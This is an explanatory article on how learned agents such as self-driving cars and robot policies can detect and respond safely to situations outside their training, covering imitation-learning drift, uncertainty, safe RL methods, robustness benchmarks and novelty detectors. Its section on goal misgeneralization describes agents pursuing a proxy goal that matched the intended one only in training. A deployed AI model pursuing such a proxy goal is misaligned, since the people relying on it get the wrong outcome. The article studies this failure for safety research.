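# How learned agents can act safely in situations their training did not cover

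## What is an unfamiliar situation for a learned agent?

A learned agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired from data. Such programs steer cars, guide robot arms, play video games and operate other software. Their designers can train and test them in only a finite number of situations, and new ones keep arising, such as an encounter with a new kind of vehicle or a road surface that nobody recorded. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have long studied how an agent can avoid doing harm in a situation its data did not prepare it for, and this is one of the standard problems of AI safety research.

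Acting safely in an unfamiliar situation is easier if the agent has a reliable simulator of its surroundings, because it can work out what an action will do before taking it. It is also easier if the agent has practiced handling the danger, because it can repeat what it practiced. In the hard version of the problem, the agent has neither advantage. Stating this version exactly requires a few definitions.

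### How an agent learns to act

An agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In a self-driving car, the observations might be camera images and a speed reading, and the actions a steering angle and a pressure on the brake or accelerator. Researchers usually describe the world in which a policy operates as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP as a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P and a reward function R. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the numerical reward for that choice. The agent aims to maximize the sum of γ^t · R(s_t, a_t) over all time steps t, where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count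 for less.

An agent can acquire a policy in two main ways. In *reinforcement learning*, it tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to favor the actions that earned more. Hodge, Paterson and Habli note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) that autonomous machines tend to use versions of this method that never build a model of the environment. The resulting policy reflects which actions worked, without a separate account of why they worked. *Behavior cloning* uses no reward. Engineers record an expert, such as a human driver, as a list of observations paired with actions, and train a neural network to predict the action from the observation.

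A learned agent's actions help determine what it sees next, unlike the outputs of a program that labels photographs. A car that steers slightly too far left, for example, will next see the road from slightly too far left. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, call physical interaction a closed loop for this reason. The loop matters most for behavior cloning, because a good driver's records contain few views from the wrong part of the lane.

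Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound the size of this effect in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a cloned policy chooses wrongly with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over a run of T steps. The bound grows with the square of T because the policy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake at each step, and that mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it gets every later step wrong too. With one error per thousand steps and a run of 100 steps, isolated errors would add up to 0.1 mistakes on average, while the bound allows 10. In some problems, the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

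The result can be worse for agents that choose continuous quantities, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system where small disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two possible worlds that would produce the same expert recordings. A policy that imitates the expert well will destabilize one of them, and the learner cannot find out which one it is in. The proof applies to smooth policies that are deterministic or add only a fixed kind of noise. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid the exponential growth, as can ordinary cloning when the expert's data are spread widely enough. The proof also assumes that the learner does not know how the world responds to its actions. Methods exist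 that use this knowledge to avoid the exponential growth, though they may need a great deal of computation.

So an agent can reach an unfamiliar situation without any change in the world, simply by drifting there.

### A mattress, a sheet of ice and the wrong address

The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of situations from which the agent learned its policy. A situation is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when the training distribution does not cover it or makes it very improbable. This is a working definition, and Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no generally agreed one. They distinguish two ideas that the term tends to conflate. One is a change in the source of the data between training and use. The other is the competence of a particular model, which may fail on a rare input even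 though nothing has changed, because its training set held too few similar cases.

Safety engineers also define a machine's *operational design domain*, the conditions for which its designers commit to showing that it is safe. A situation can fall inside this domain and still be unfamiliar to the machine. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that reads traffic signs and is meant for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the car may never have learned that sign.

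Suppose a car learned to drive on empty streets in dry weather, with a reward for bringing its passenger to the right address. It then encounters a mattress in its lane. The steering, brakes and tires work as before, but the camera image resembles nothing in training. The policy still outputs a steering angle, as it does for every image, but nothing in its training makes that angle a sensible one.

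On another morning the street is as empty as usual, but a thin sheet of clear ice covers it. The camera image may look normal. P has changed, so the same brake pressure at the same speed now leads to a different next state. The car can learn this only from what happens after it acts, or from a sensor that responds to grip. Gao and colleagues note more generally that an image can reveal an object's shape but leave its mass or friction uncertain.

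Nasvytis and colleagues draw a similar distinction, calling an anomaly *sensory* if it changes only what the agent observes and *semantic* if it changes how the environment works. Ice is clearly semantic. The mattress fits less neatly, because their sensory cases are disturbances like a smudge on the lens, which keeps corrupting the readings while the road stays clear, whereas a mattress is really there and the car can hit it. A smudge and a mattress would both make the image look strange, so the car can't tell which it is facing from strangeness alone. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a finer division, by where a shift enters: the starting state, the transitions, the reward, the observations or the way the policy itself runs on its hardware or software.

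The third kind of unfamiliarity concerns the goal. Suppose that during training every address was at the far end of a street. Driving to the end of the street then earned the same reward as driving to the address, and the car may have learned to do the former. If so, when it is sent to a house halfway along a street, it stays in its lane but drives past the house. Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced such failures in video games and, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), call them *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer itself into arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent causes only accidents.

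Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that better training cannot, in general, remove the ambiguity, and gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and one day finds a vase there. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or unimportant, and all three possibilities are consistent with the robot's training. Designers could add vases to the data, but they cannot add every object that might be on a counter, so the robot needs information from another source.

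### What a die can and cannot teach

The vase illustrates one kind of uncertainty. Statisticians divide uncertainty into *aleatoric* (from the Latin for dice) and *epistemic* (from the Greek for knowledge). The roll of a fair die involves aleatoric uncertainty, because someone who knows the die is fair still cannot predict the next number, even after watching a thousand more rolls. If the die may be loaded, there is also epistemic uncertainty about how it is loaded, which watching those rolls would greatly reduce.

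The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one measures. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, observe that if we knew a die's starting position and every movement, we could calculate the result of the roll from physics, and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain. Similarly, whether the next bend is slippery seems random from camera images alone, but a car with a thermometer and a grip sensor can largely determine it.

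More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often define it as the part that more data would remove. That definition holds for the loaded die but can fail for the car. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small example that has two regions. All training data come from the first, where outcomes are coin flips that reveal nothing about the second. In the second region, a single hidden bit fixes the outcome. However many observations the learner collects in the first region, its uncertainty about the second stays at exactly one bit, and one observation in the second region removes it. If the first region is dry streets and the second is ice, the car would learn nothing about ice from another million dry kilometers. A few icy trips among the records would help in principle, but the number of records the learner needs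 is inversely proportional to the share of icy trips. If ice occurs on one trip in a million, the car would learn almost nothing about ice from ten thousand recorded trips.

An agent that faces aleatoric uncertainty and knows the odds can leave a safety margin, as a driver does near a playground. If the uncertainty is epistemic, the agent's estimate of the odds is unreliable, and a margin computed from that estimate may be far too small.

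### The problem and its two missing resources

In the hard version of the problem, a deployed agent with a fixed policy meets an OOD situation that may be dangerous and must act before anyone can retrain it. The agent has neither an accurate model of how the world will respond to its actions nor any experience of the danger, either its own or from recorded examples.

In *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) propose that an agent improvise an escape when a new situation makes the available models highly unreliable and invalidates any regions of "safe" states or actions that engineers worked out beforehand. For example, a car on ice that predicts its stopping distance from dry-road physics will get it wrong and may not signal any uncertainty. A correct model would let the car compare braking with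 swerving before doing either, and recordings of skids would have let engineers train it to recognize a skid and practice recovering. But such recordings are scarce because some data are too dangerous or too expensive to collect, as Hodge and colleagues mention.

In an unfamiliar situation, an agent usually still has records of ordinary operation, often a great many, which at least show what normal looks like. It also has its current sensor readings, including the effects of its most recent action. It may also have someone to ask and a way to stop.

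None of the four is certain. Records of ordinary driving can miss whole kinds of ordinary situations, as the rare European sign shows, and a sensor may itself have failed. A human supervisor may answer too late. Stopping is often safe, and Nasvytis and colleagues give parking at the side of the road as an example of a sensible reaction. But hard braking on ice can start a slide, and a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

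### Noticing and responding

To act safely in an unfamiliar situation, an agent has to notice that the situation is new and respond in a way that keeps harm small. Maguire and colleagues' system has one component that detects emergencies and another that generates a response. Plaut organizes a research agenda around the same two problems, and notes that research on detection has concentrated on standard settings such as image classification and focused less on agents.

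The parts can fail separately. A detector may miss the mattress, or raise so many false alarms at shadows that the car is unusable. It may also recognize a real hazard too late. At 50 kilometers per hour a car covers about 14 meters each second, so an alarm that comes half a second after the last moment for braking is about 7 meters too late. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls an alarm that triggers no timely and available response "diagnostic evidence, not protection evidence." The usual measure of a detector, AUROC, doesn't capture this kind of failure. It is the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one. The paper warns that two detectors with similar AUROC can differ in safety value because one of them gives its alert after the last safe moment to intervene.

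In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research questions about accidents with learning systems, Amodei, Olah and colleagues considered a model that learns from one distribution, p₀, and then works under another, p*. They wanted the model to perform well on p* often, and to know when it was performing badly. For example, a cleaning robot might use harsh cleaning agents that work well on factory floors but could do great damage in an office. If the office contained pets, a robot that had never seen one might try to wash them with soap. The researchers worried most that a system outside its training distribution may perform badly while wrongly assuming that it is performing well.

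Most of their discussion of this problem dealt with detection. As responses, they suggested asking humans, while noting that it may be unclear what to ask and that an emergency may leave no time. They also pointed to mathematical methods for choosing cautious policies, which to their knowledge nobody had yet combined with OOD detection. An agent might also gather information, for instance by moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear well, or by first trying a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting. They called responding properly to OOD information a "mostly unexplored challenge" for reinforcement learning agents. Researchers have since built test suites for detection in agents, including *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly. They have also built systems that respond, such as the navigation robot in *InFeR* (2025), which backs up through states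 it knows to be safe or turns away from whatever looks unfamiliar, and halts to seek human help if repeated attempts fail.

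## Why do more training and ordinary safety methods not settle the matter?

Robotics and reinforcement learning already have many safety methods, but most of them need an accurate model of the world, some experience of the danger, or a description of the danger written in advance. In the hard version of the problem of unfamiliar situations, the agent by definition has neither the model nor the experience, and designers cannot describe a danger they did not foresee.

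### Rules, filters and recovery policies

A *constrained MDP* adds a cost function C and a limit d to the ordinary MDP. The agent still maximizes its reward, but only among policies whose expected total cost is at most d. For a car, C might be 1 whenever it leaves the road and 0 otherwise. Designers often use a simpler method and subtract a penalty, λC, from the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020) points out that the weight λ is hard to choose, because too small a penalty produces unsafe actions and too large a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything. Both methods also require somebody to write C. Similarly, somebody has to write the rules for a *shield*, a program that corrects the agent's actions when they would break rules written in formal logic.

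A broad rule such as "never hit anything solid" covers the mattress in principle, but the car would still have to work out that the mattress is solid from an image unlike any in its training.

A *safety filter* instead uses a model to predict where an action will lead, and overrides the action if the car would leave a region that engineers have calculated to be safe. Suppose the filter assumes a friction coefficient μ of 0.8, about right for dry asphalt. At 50 kilometers per hour it computes a braking distance, v²/(2μg), of 12 meters, so it lets the car continue toward an obstacle 20 meters away. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, the car needs 98 meters to stop. Some filters also estimate how wrong the model may be, but Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) note in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* that such methods generally make strict assumptions,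 such as that the dynamics are linear or that disturbances add to the state.

A *recovery policy* takes over when the ordinary policy is about to violate a constraint. Engineers usually train both the recovery policy and the program that decides when to switch to it on examples of violations. If they have no recordings of a car skidding, for instance, they can't train either one this way to handle skids.

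### Practicing in a sandbox

An agent that learns purely by trial and error provably cannot rule out irreparable errors, so collecting the missing examples on real roads does not solve the problem. The agent can, however, practice in simulation, where a crash does no real damage.

Zhang and colleagues' method, CARL, trains in simulated environments that differ in some hidden property, such as the width of the car. It learns an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same task, that predicts the next state and whether that state is catastrophic. The catastrophe predictions require safety labels from the simulator. In a new environment, CARL compares action sequences A and picks the one with the highest R(A) − λg(A). R(A) is the average predicted reward, and g(A) adds up, over the predicted states, the share of networks that predict a catastrophe. A tight turn therefore scores lower if some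 of the networks predict a collision, as they might for a wide car.

In the driving test, the training cars were 0.05 to 0.1 units wide. With a car 0.2 units wide, CARL was the only method tested that made the turn, which it did by driving slowly and swinging wide. In a pole-balancing task, with a pole three times as long as any in training, CARL still failed in nearly every attempt, though later than the other methods did.

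Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without safety labels, which judged each action sequence by the worse half of its predicted rewards. It helped in pole balancing. With a simulated running robot that had a disabled joint, it earned about 750 points, compared with almost 1,200 for a similar method without caution and 1,400 for CARL with labels. Caution worked much better on the robot task when someone had labeled the catastrophes. In every task, the kind of catastrophe was the same in practice and in the test.

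Grbic and Risi gave their agent an "instinct", a second network that evolves over many generations and stays fixed while the agent learns. For each component of the movement, the instinct outputs its own action and a number s between 0 and 1. The agent carries out s times the policy's action plus (1 − s) times the instinctive one. In a flat arena with four hazard zones, the agent had to find out by trial which of four goals gave a reward. It entered the zones 0.05 times on average while learning, compared with 75.9 times for an agent that started from scratch. An agent that evolved without an instinct is a fairer comparison. It entered the zones only 0.03 times but often failed to get near the goals. So evolution alone was enough to teach avoidance, and the instinct let the agent reach the goals as well.

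This is impressive for learning a new task near a known danger. But the zones never moved, the agent had eight sensors measuring its distance from them, and during evolution it lost ten points for every step inside them.

### Lava in a new place

An agent can also fail to recognize a danger that it has met many times. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, placed agents in grid worlds of five by five cells, each with one goal and one cell of lava. The worlds differed only in layout. Reaching the goal earned +1 and touching the lava earned −1. In the harder variant, the agent saw only the cells around it and uncovered the map as it moved.

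The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the total reward that will follow each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Even after training on 1,000 layouts, the standard version walked into lava in some new ones, although Kenton and colleagues mention earlier experiments in similar worlds where 10,000 layouts were enough for perfect generalization. Two modifications reduced these catastrophes considerably, even with very few training layouts. The first averaged the estimates of nine separately trained networks. In one example, a single network rated the step into the lava highest, while the average did not. The second added a *blocking classifier*, a network trained on the agent's recorded catastrophes. It blocked any action it rated as too likely to end in lava, and the agent moved on to its next choice. With more than 100 training layouts, agents with the blocker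 alone solved fewer new worlds than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker was overcautious.

Kenton and colleagues then used CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels in which a character must run and jump from the left to a coin on the right. (Langosco and colleagues later used the game to produce goal misgeneralization by moving the coin.) In their simplified version, lava was the only obstacle. They trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels, and combined the five either by majority vote or by averaging their action probabilities. Neither method significantly changed the number of catastrophes.

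A jump in CoinRun takes about five steps to land, and the character cannot change course in the air. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the experiments, suspects that combining the agents also made consecutive actions less consistent, so the character might start one agent's jump and continue with another's. A blocker like the one used in the grid worlds has a related weakness, because it stops only actions that lead to disaster immediately.

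The ensemble was more useful for warning of falls. Kenton and colleagues computed U = αμ + βσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' estimates of future reward, and tested whether U could predict a fall. With 10 training levels, including σ improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps ahead, and even less with more training levels. But a warning one step before the character reaches the lava is too late if the character is already in mid-jump, even if a human takes over at once.

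### The vase, premise by premise

One could reply that 1,000 layouts were too few. Plaut's coffee robot is meant to show that there are gaps which more data of the same sort cannot fill, and the argument is easier to judge when its steps stand apart:

1. During training the counter held only mugs and ingredients, so nothing in the data shows how breaking a vase affects the reward.
2. At least three reward functions therefore fit the data equally well. They agree about coffee, and they differ in whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral.
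3. A robot that learns from these data alone ends up with the same policy, whichever of the three its designers had in mind.
4. If a vase stands in the way, that policy either breaks it or spares it, and under at least one of the three reward functions this is the wrong choice.

Training the robot with vases on the counter would close the gap only for vases, and Plaut adds that some situations did not exist when the robot was trained. The gaps can include ordinary situations. Plaut cites a collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, which US investigators attributed partly to the car's inability to identify someone crossing outside a normal crosswalk. A human watching every action could supply the missing information, but that becomes impractical with many robots, and people may react too slowly. A second AI system could watch instead, but it may misgeneralize in the same way.

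The argument's weak point is the phrase "from these data alone" in the third premise. Three reward functions can fit the data equally well without being equally plausible. Few people who own a coffee robot want their vases broken, and a robot that had learned this from other data would have good reason to steer around the vase. The argument is sound for a robot trained only on the coffee task, but it weakens as the robot learns more from other sources.

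### Does safe behavior carry over to new tasks?

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that safe behavior carries over to new tasks less readily than skill does, partly because of the nature of safety itself rather than the training method. If so, more training won't necessarily improve both together.

The proof concerns simple machines whose next state is Ax + Bu + Dw, where x is the current state, u the action and w a disturbance. A task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for each deviation of the state from zero, and a fixed matrix R sets the penalty for acting. Each Q has a best controller, K_unsafe(Q), for random disturbances that average zero, and a safe controller, K_safe(Q), which does as well as possible under the worst disturbances of limited total size. The *Lipschitz constant*, written Lip, measures how sharply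 the right controller changes with the task, as the largest ratio of the change in K to the change in Q. A mapping with a high constant is generally harder to learn from examples, because knowing the controller for one task helps less in predicting the controller for a similar task.

Under three technical conditions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe).

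‖A‖ measures how much of the state can carry over to the next step, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the extreme directions of A, B and R line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖), which is about 17 for ‖A‖ = 0.01. Once ‖A‖ exceeds 1/6, the factor falls below one and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe controller is harder to learn. So the guarantee is strongest for machines that settle quickly on their own, where the ordinary controller hardly changes from task to task. In simulations, the safe mapping had the higher constant throughout, even when the conditions failed.

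Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to imitate either a teacher that considered safety or one that ignored it. In one setting, the agent flew a simulated quadcopter to different targets. In the other, a small language model (LLaMA-3.2, with one billion parameters) imitated GPT-5.2 on office tasks in customer-management software. The errors measure how far the agent's actions were from its teacher's, on a different scale in each setting.

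| Agent and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter, avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter, withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Office agent, ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Office agent, follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The experiments cover only imitation learning, and a large imitation error does not necessarily mean an accident. Even so, safe behavior transferred poorly when only the targets changed and the forbidden zones stayed where they were.

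### Small changes for large robot policies

The agents discussed so far were mostly small networks that learned to play one game or control one machine. Robotics now also uses *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They are often trained on many kinds of robot data. Researchers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket, and many of the models score above 90%.

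LIBERO's test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and some success rates fell from above 90% to 0%. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for where it had stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements as before. They conclude that the models had memorized their movements. The successor benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), reports the same behavior but cautions that it does not by itself prove that memorization is the cause.

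Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *LIBERO-Plus* and found that moving the camera or changing the robot arm's starting pose lowered performance the most. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the better models, dropped from 97.1% to 59.7% with the camera moved and to 37.2% with the arm in a new pose, while a new background lowered its score by less than five points.

The world can also change after the robot has started. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran each task twice, with the same actions up to a set moment. In one run, they then moved the target, shifted the camera or made some other change. All fourteen policies succeeded less often with the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Of the runs that would have succeeded without it, 20.8% to 56.1% failed.

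*LIBERO-Pro2.0* is the broadest of these tests, with 17 policies and 42 kinds of change. Changes during a task lowered success by 26.5 points on average. For five policies, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested simple reactions to such a change. Pausing raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of them but lowered it by 16 points for the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT. Moving the arm back to its earlier pose made little difference to the four but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 32 points. The experimenters triggered these reactions themselves, so the robots did not have to detect the change.

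### What broader training does achieve

A defender of more training can argue that the solution to these failures is broader data. A model trained on enough of the world would seldom encounter a situation far from anything it has seen, and it might also learn in general what is dangerous, including that people don't want their vases broken.

There is good evidence that broader training leaves fewer situations unfamiliar. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings with varied scenes. Its overall score on their test rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that extra training on eight tasks raised one model's success rate on other tasks from 47.9% to 70.1% under five kinds of change. With obstacles in the robot's path, the rate rose from about 20% to 96%. Policies have also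 improved without training for the test. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus with no additional training, compared with 69.6% for the best such model a year earlier.

It is less clear that pretraining on robot data causes the improvement. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a policy without large-scale pretraining of this kind succeeded 96.2% of the time with changed starting poses, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with rearranged objects.

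The gains are uneven, too. Fei and colleagues' additional recordings raised success with a new starting pose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, and the extra training in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* left success under camera changes at 20.8%. In both cases the extra training covered the same kinds of change as the test. It brought those changes inside the training distribution, as the defender predicts, but the results are little evidence about other kinds of change. The five policies tested in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also did much worse when certain changes were combined, succeeding only 9% to 13% of the time, compared with 70% to 99% when the same changes came one at a time. Forty-two kinds of change make 861 possible pairs and 11,480 triples, and although many of these would be harmless or impossible, no training set will contain all the rest.

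Evidence for a learned sense of danger is thinner. The LIBERO tests score whether a robot finishes its task but don't score harm separately. The office experiment of Slutzky and colleagues comes closer to testing for such a sense. GPT-5.2 could serve as the safe teacher with only written safety requirements in its prompt, which suggests that a large pretrained model can apply a described danger to many tasks. Its small student also had broad pretraining, but copied the safe behavior much less accurately on new tasks. However, neither model had to recognize a danger that nobody had pointed out, because the teacher's prompt described the dangers and the student learned from examples of how to handle them.

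## How can an agent notice that a situation is new?

A *novelty detector* is a program that scores how much the current situation differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually build one using only records of ordinary operation.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, found that how undecided a policy was between actions had little to do with how badly the situation matched a learned model of the world, so indecision may be an unreliable sign that a situation is new. They also warn against waiting for the reward to fall, because by then it may be too late to recover.

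### Distance and density

The simplest detector would check each sensor reading against its usual range, but it would miss unusual combinations of ordinary readings. Suppose a car records its engine speed and road speed, each standardized to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. Values of 2 and −2 are equally ordinary for either reading. The pair (2, 2) describes a car driving fast with its engine running fast, while (2, −2) describes an engine running fast in a car that hardly moves, as when the wheels spin on ice.

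The squared *Mahalanobis distance* separates the two pairs. Engineers fit it to the mean μ of the training data and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the readings vary together. The score of a new set of readings x is

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ),

where λI is a small correction for cases in which the data determine Σ poorly. For two standardized readings a and b with correlation ρ, and no correction, the formula becomes (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²). The pair (2, 2) scores (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or about 4, and the pair (2, −2) scores (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, which is 80. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about 12% of ordinary pairs score at least as high as (2, 2), and practically none score as high as (2, −2).

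The formula assumes that ordinary data form one roughly elliptical cloud. A car that is always either parking or driving on the motorway produces two clouds, and the mean lies between them. The detector would then give its lowest score to a speed at which the car has never driven.

A *kernel density estimate* avoids this assumption by placing a small bump K on each of the n training records x_i and adding the bumps up:

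p̂(x) = (1 / nh^d) Σ K((x − x_i) / h), with the score z = −log(p̂(x) + ε).

Here d is the number of readings, ε prevents a logarithm of zero, and h sets the width of the bumps. If h is too small, ordinary situations that fall between two records look new. If it is too large, the bumps cover real gaps in the records. The method also needs far more data as the number of readings grows. Dividing each reading into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two readings but 100 million for eight, so most cells will be empty, even those that represent ordinary situations.

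Density methods also flag rare but familiar situations as new. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, tested several on simulated machines. In two of the tasks, the machine moves into a stable position and stays there. The opening movement fills only a small part of each recording, so these methods scored it as more abnormal than the disturbances they were meant to detect. Their AUROC often fell below 0.5, the level of chance.

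### Copying the observation

An *autoencoder* is a pair of networks that engineers train to copy ordinary observations. The encoder f compresses an observation into a short code, and the decoder g rebuilds the observation from the code. The score is the *reconstruction error*,

z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖².

An autoencoder that has only copied images of empty streets will probably omit or blur a mattress in the road, so the error will be large. But *OOD-RL-Bench* cautions that a powerful autoencoder can sometimes copy things it has never seen. In that case, the error for the mattress would be small.

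Reconstruction error also measures how much of the image is wrong, not how much the error matters. A small dangerous object may change fewer pixels than a harmless shadow. Zollicoffer and colleagues plotted reconstruction errors in a small grid world before and after they added lava near the goal. The two sets of errors overlapped so much that no threshold seemed to separate them.

None of these detectors can identify clear ice from a camera image that looks normal. Delayed sensor readings cause a similar problem, because each one describes an ordinary state, but too late. Engineers can give a detector more information by including the action and the next state in its input x. They can also train a model to predict the next state.

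### Disagreement and prediction error

For *ensemble disagreement*, engineers train M networks on different random samples of the same ordinary transitions. Each network predicts the next state from the current state and action. The score is the variance of their predictions ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ around the average prediction s̄:

z = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ − s̄‖².

The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and diverge where they had little. The score needs no observed outcome, so it can trigger the alarm before the agent acts. But for the same reason, it misses ice when the image, speed and brake pressure are the same as on a dry road. The networks then receive the same inputs as in training and agree just as closely.

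The *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM) of Haider and colleagues compares the predictions with what happens next. It consists of five networks, each of which outputs a mean and a variance for every component of the next state. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, which makes 1,000 in all, and after the agent has acted it computes

z = min ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ‖²

over these 1,000 predictions ŝ. It takes the minimum because a transition counts as ordinary if even one of the predictions was about right. Haider and colleagues also tried the variance of the predictions as a score, and it did worse than prediction error in all four of their tasks. They suspect that the networks often make the same mistake in an abnormal state, and make it confidently.

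PEDM is a model of how the world will respond, but it only has to be accurate in ordinary situations. It can therefore help even in the hard version of the problem, where the agent has no accurate model of how the world will respond. Suppose a car brakes fully at 50 kilometers per hour. With the friction coefficient of 0.8 from the earlier example, a model of dry roads predicts a speed of about 47.2 after a tenth of a second. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the speed is still about 49.6. The prediction is useless for planning a stop, but the size of the error shows that something has changed, whereas a model that was also accurate on ice would have raised no alarm.

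However, a car that rolls straight ahead at a steady speed moves on ice much as it does on asphalt. PEDM would not raise an alarm until the car brakes or steers, when it may already need grip.

A large error can also have a harmless cause, because some ordinary transitions are hard to predict, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. And PEDM misses small changes. When Haider and colleagues changed body masses or actions by 1%, its AUROC stayed near 0.5. They accept these misses because the policies lost almost no reward.

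Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Haider and colleagues kept five ordinary episodes out of training and tried the largest error in them as the threshold. This worked fairly well for three simulated machines with 750 to 1,000 held-out steps each. The fourth had 5,000 held-out steps, which gave more chances for an unusually large error and pushed the threshold too high. The mean error worked better there. A rule based on the maximum can therefore become less sensitive as engineers collect more data. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues instead use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from past cases to bound the rate of one kind of mistake.

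### Faults that show only over time

A worn joint or a smudged lens may produce errors that are too small to trigger an alarm at any single step. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds them up. Engineers choose a quantity e_t to monitor, such as the prediction error, and estimate its ordinary mean ν. The score is

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k),

where the slack k keeps small fluctuations from accumulating. Suppose the ordinary error is 1, the slack is 0.1 and a fault raises the error to 1.3. The sum then grows by 0.2 per step and reaches a threshold of 5 after 25 steps, whereas a detector that looks for single errors above 2 would never react. On the other hand, a single error of 3 adds only 1.9 to the sum, which then drains away. CUSUM therefore suits lasting changes and can miss brief ones.

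Some faults barely change even the average error. Nasvytis and colleagues built tests in which the sensors are noisy from the start, and the noise later changes its pattern but not its strength. At first each disturbance is independent of the last. Later the disturbances follow a rule such as Y_t = 0.95·Y_{t−1} + ε_t, so readings that are too high tend to be followed by others that are too high. This resembles the pair (2, −2), except that the readings are now ordinary individually and unusual as a sequence. In the simplest of these tests, PEDM did no better than chance.

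Their own detector, DEXTER, looks at the last ten steps. For each sensor reading, it computes a long list of features, such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between successive values. The list has 794 entries according to *DEEDEE* (2025). DEXTER then passes the features of each reading to an *isolation forest*, a set of random decision trees fitted to ordinary windows. Each tree splits the data at random values until a point stands alone. An unusual point tends to stand alone after few splits, which gives it a high score. The final score is the average over the m readings,

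A_t = (1/m) Σ a_d,

where a_d is the forest's score for reading d.

The variant DEXTER+C feeds A_t into a running sum. To set the threshold, Nasvytis and colleagues compute the sum's highest value in each of a set of ordinary episodes, then choose a threshold that only a target share of these episodes exceeds (1% in their experiments).

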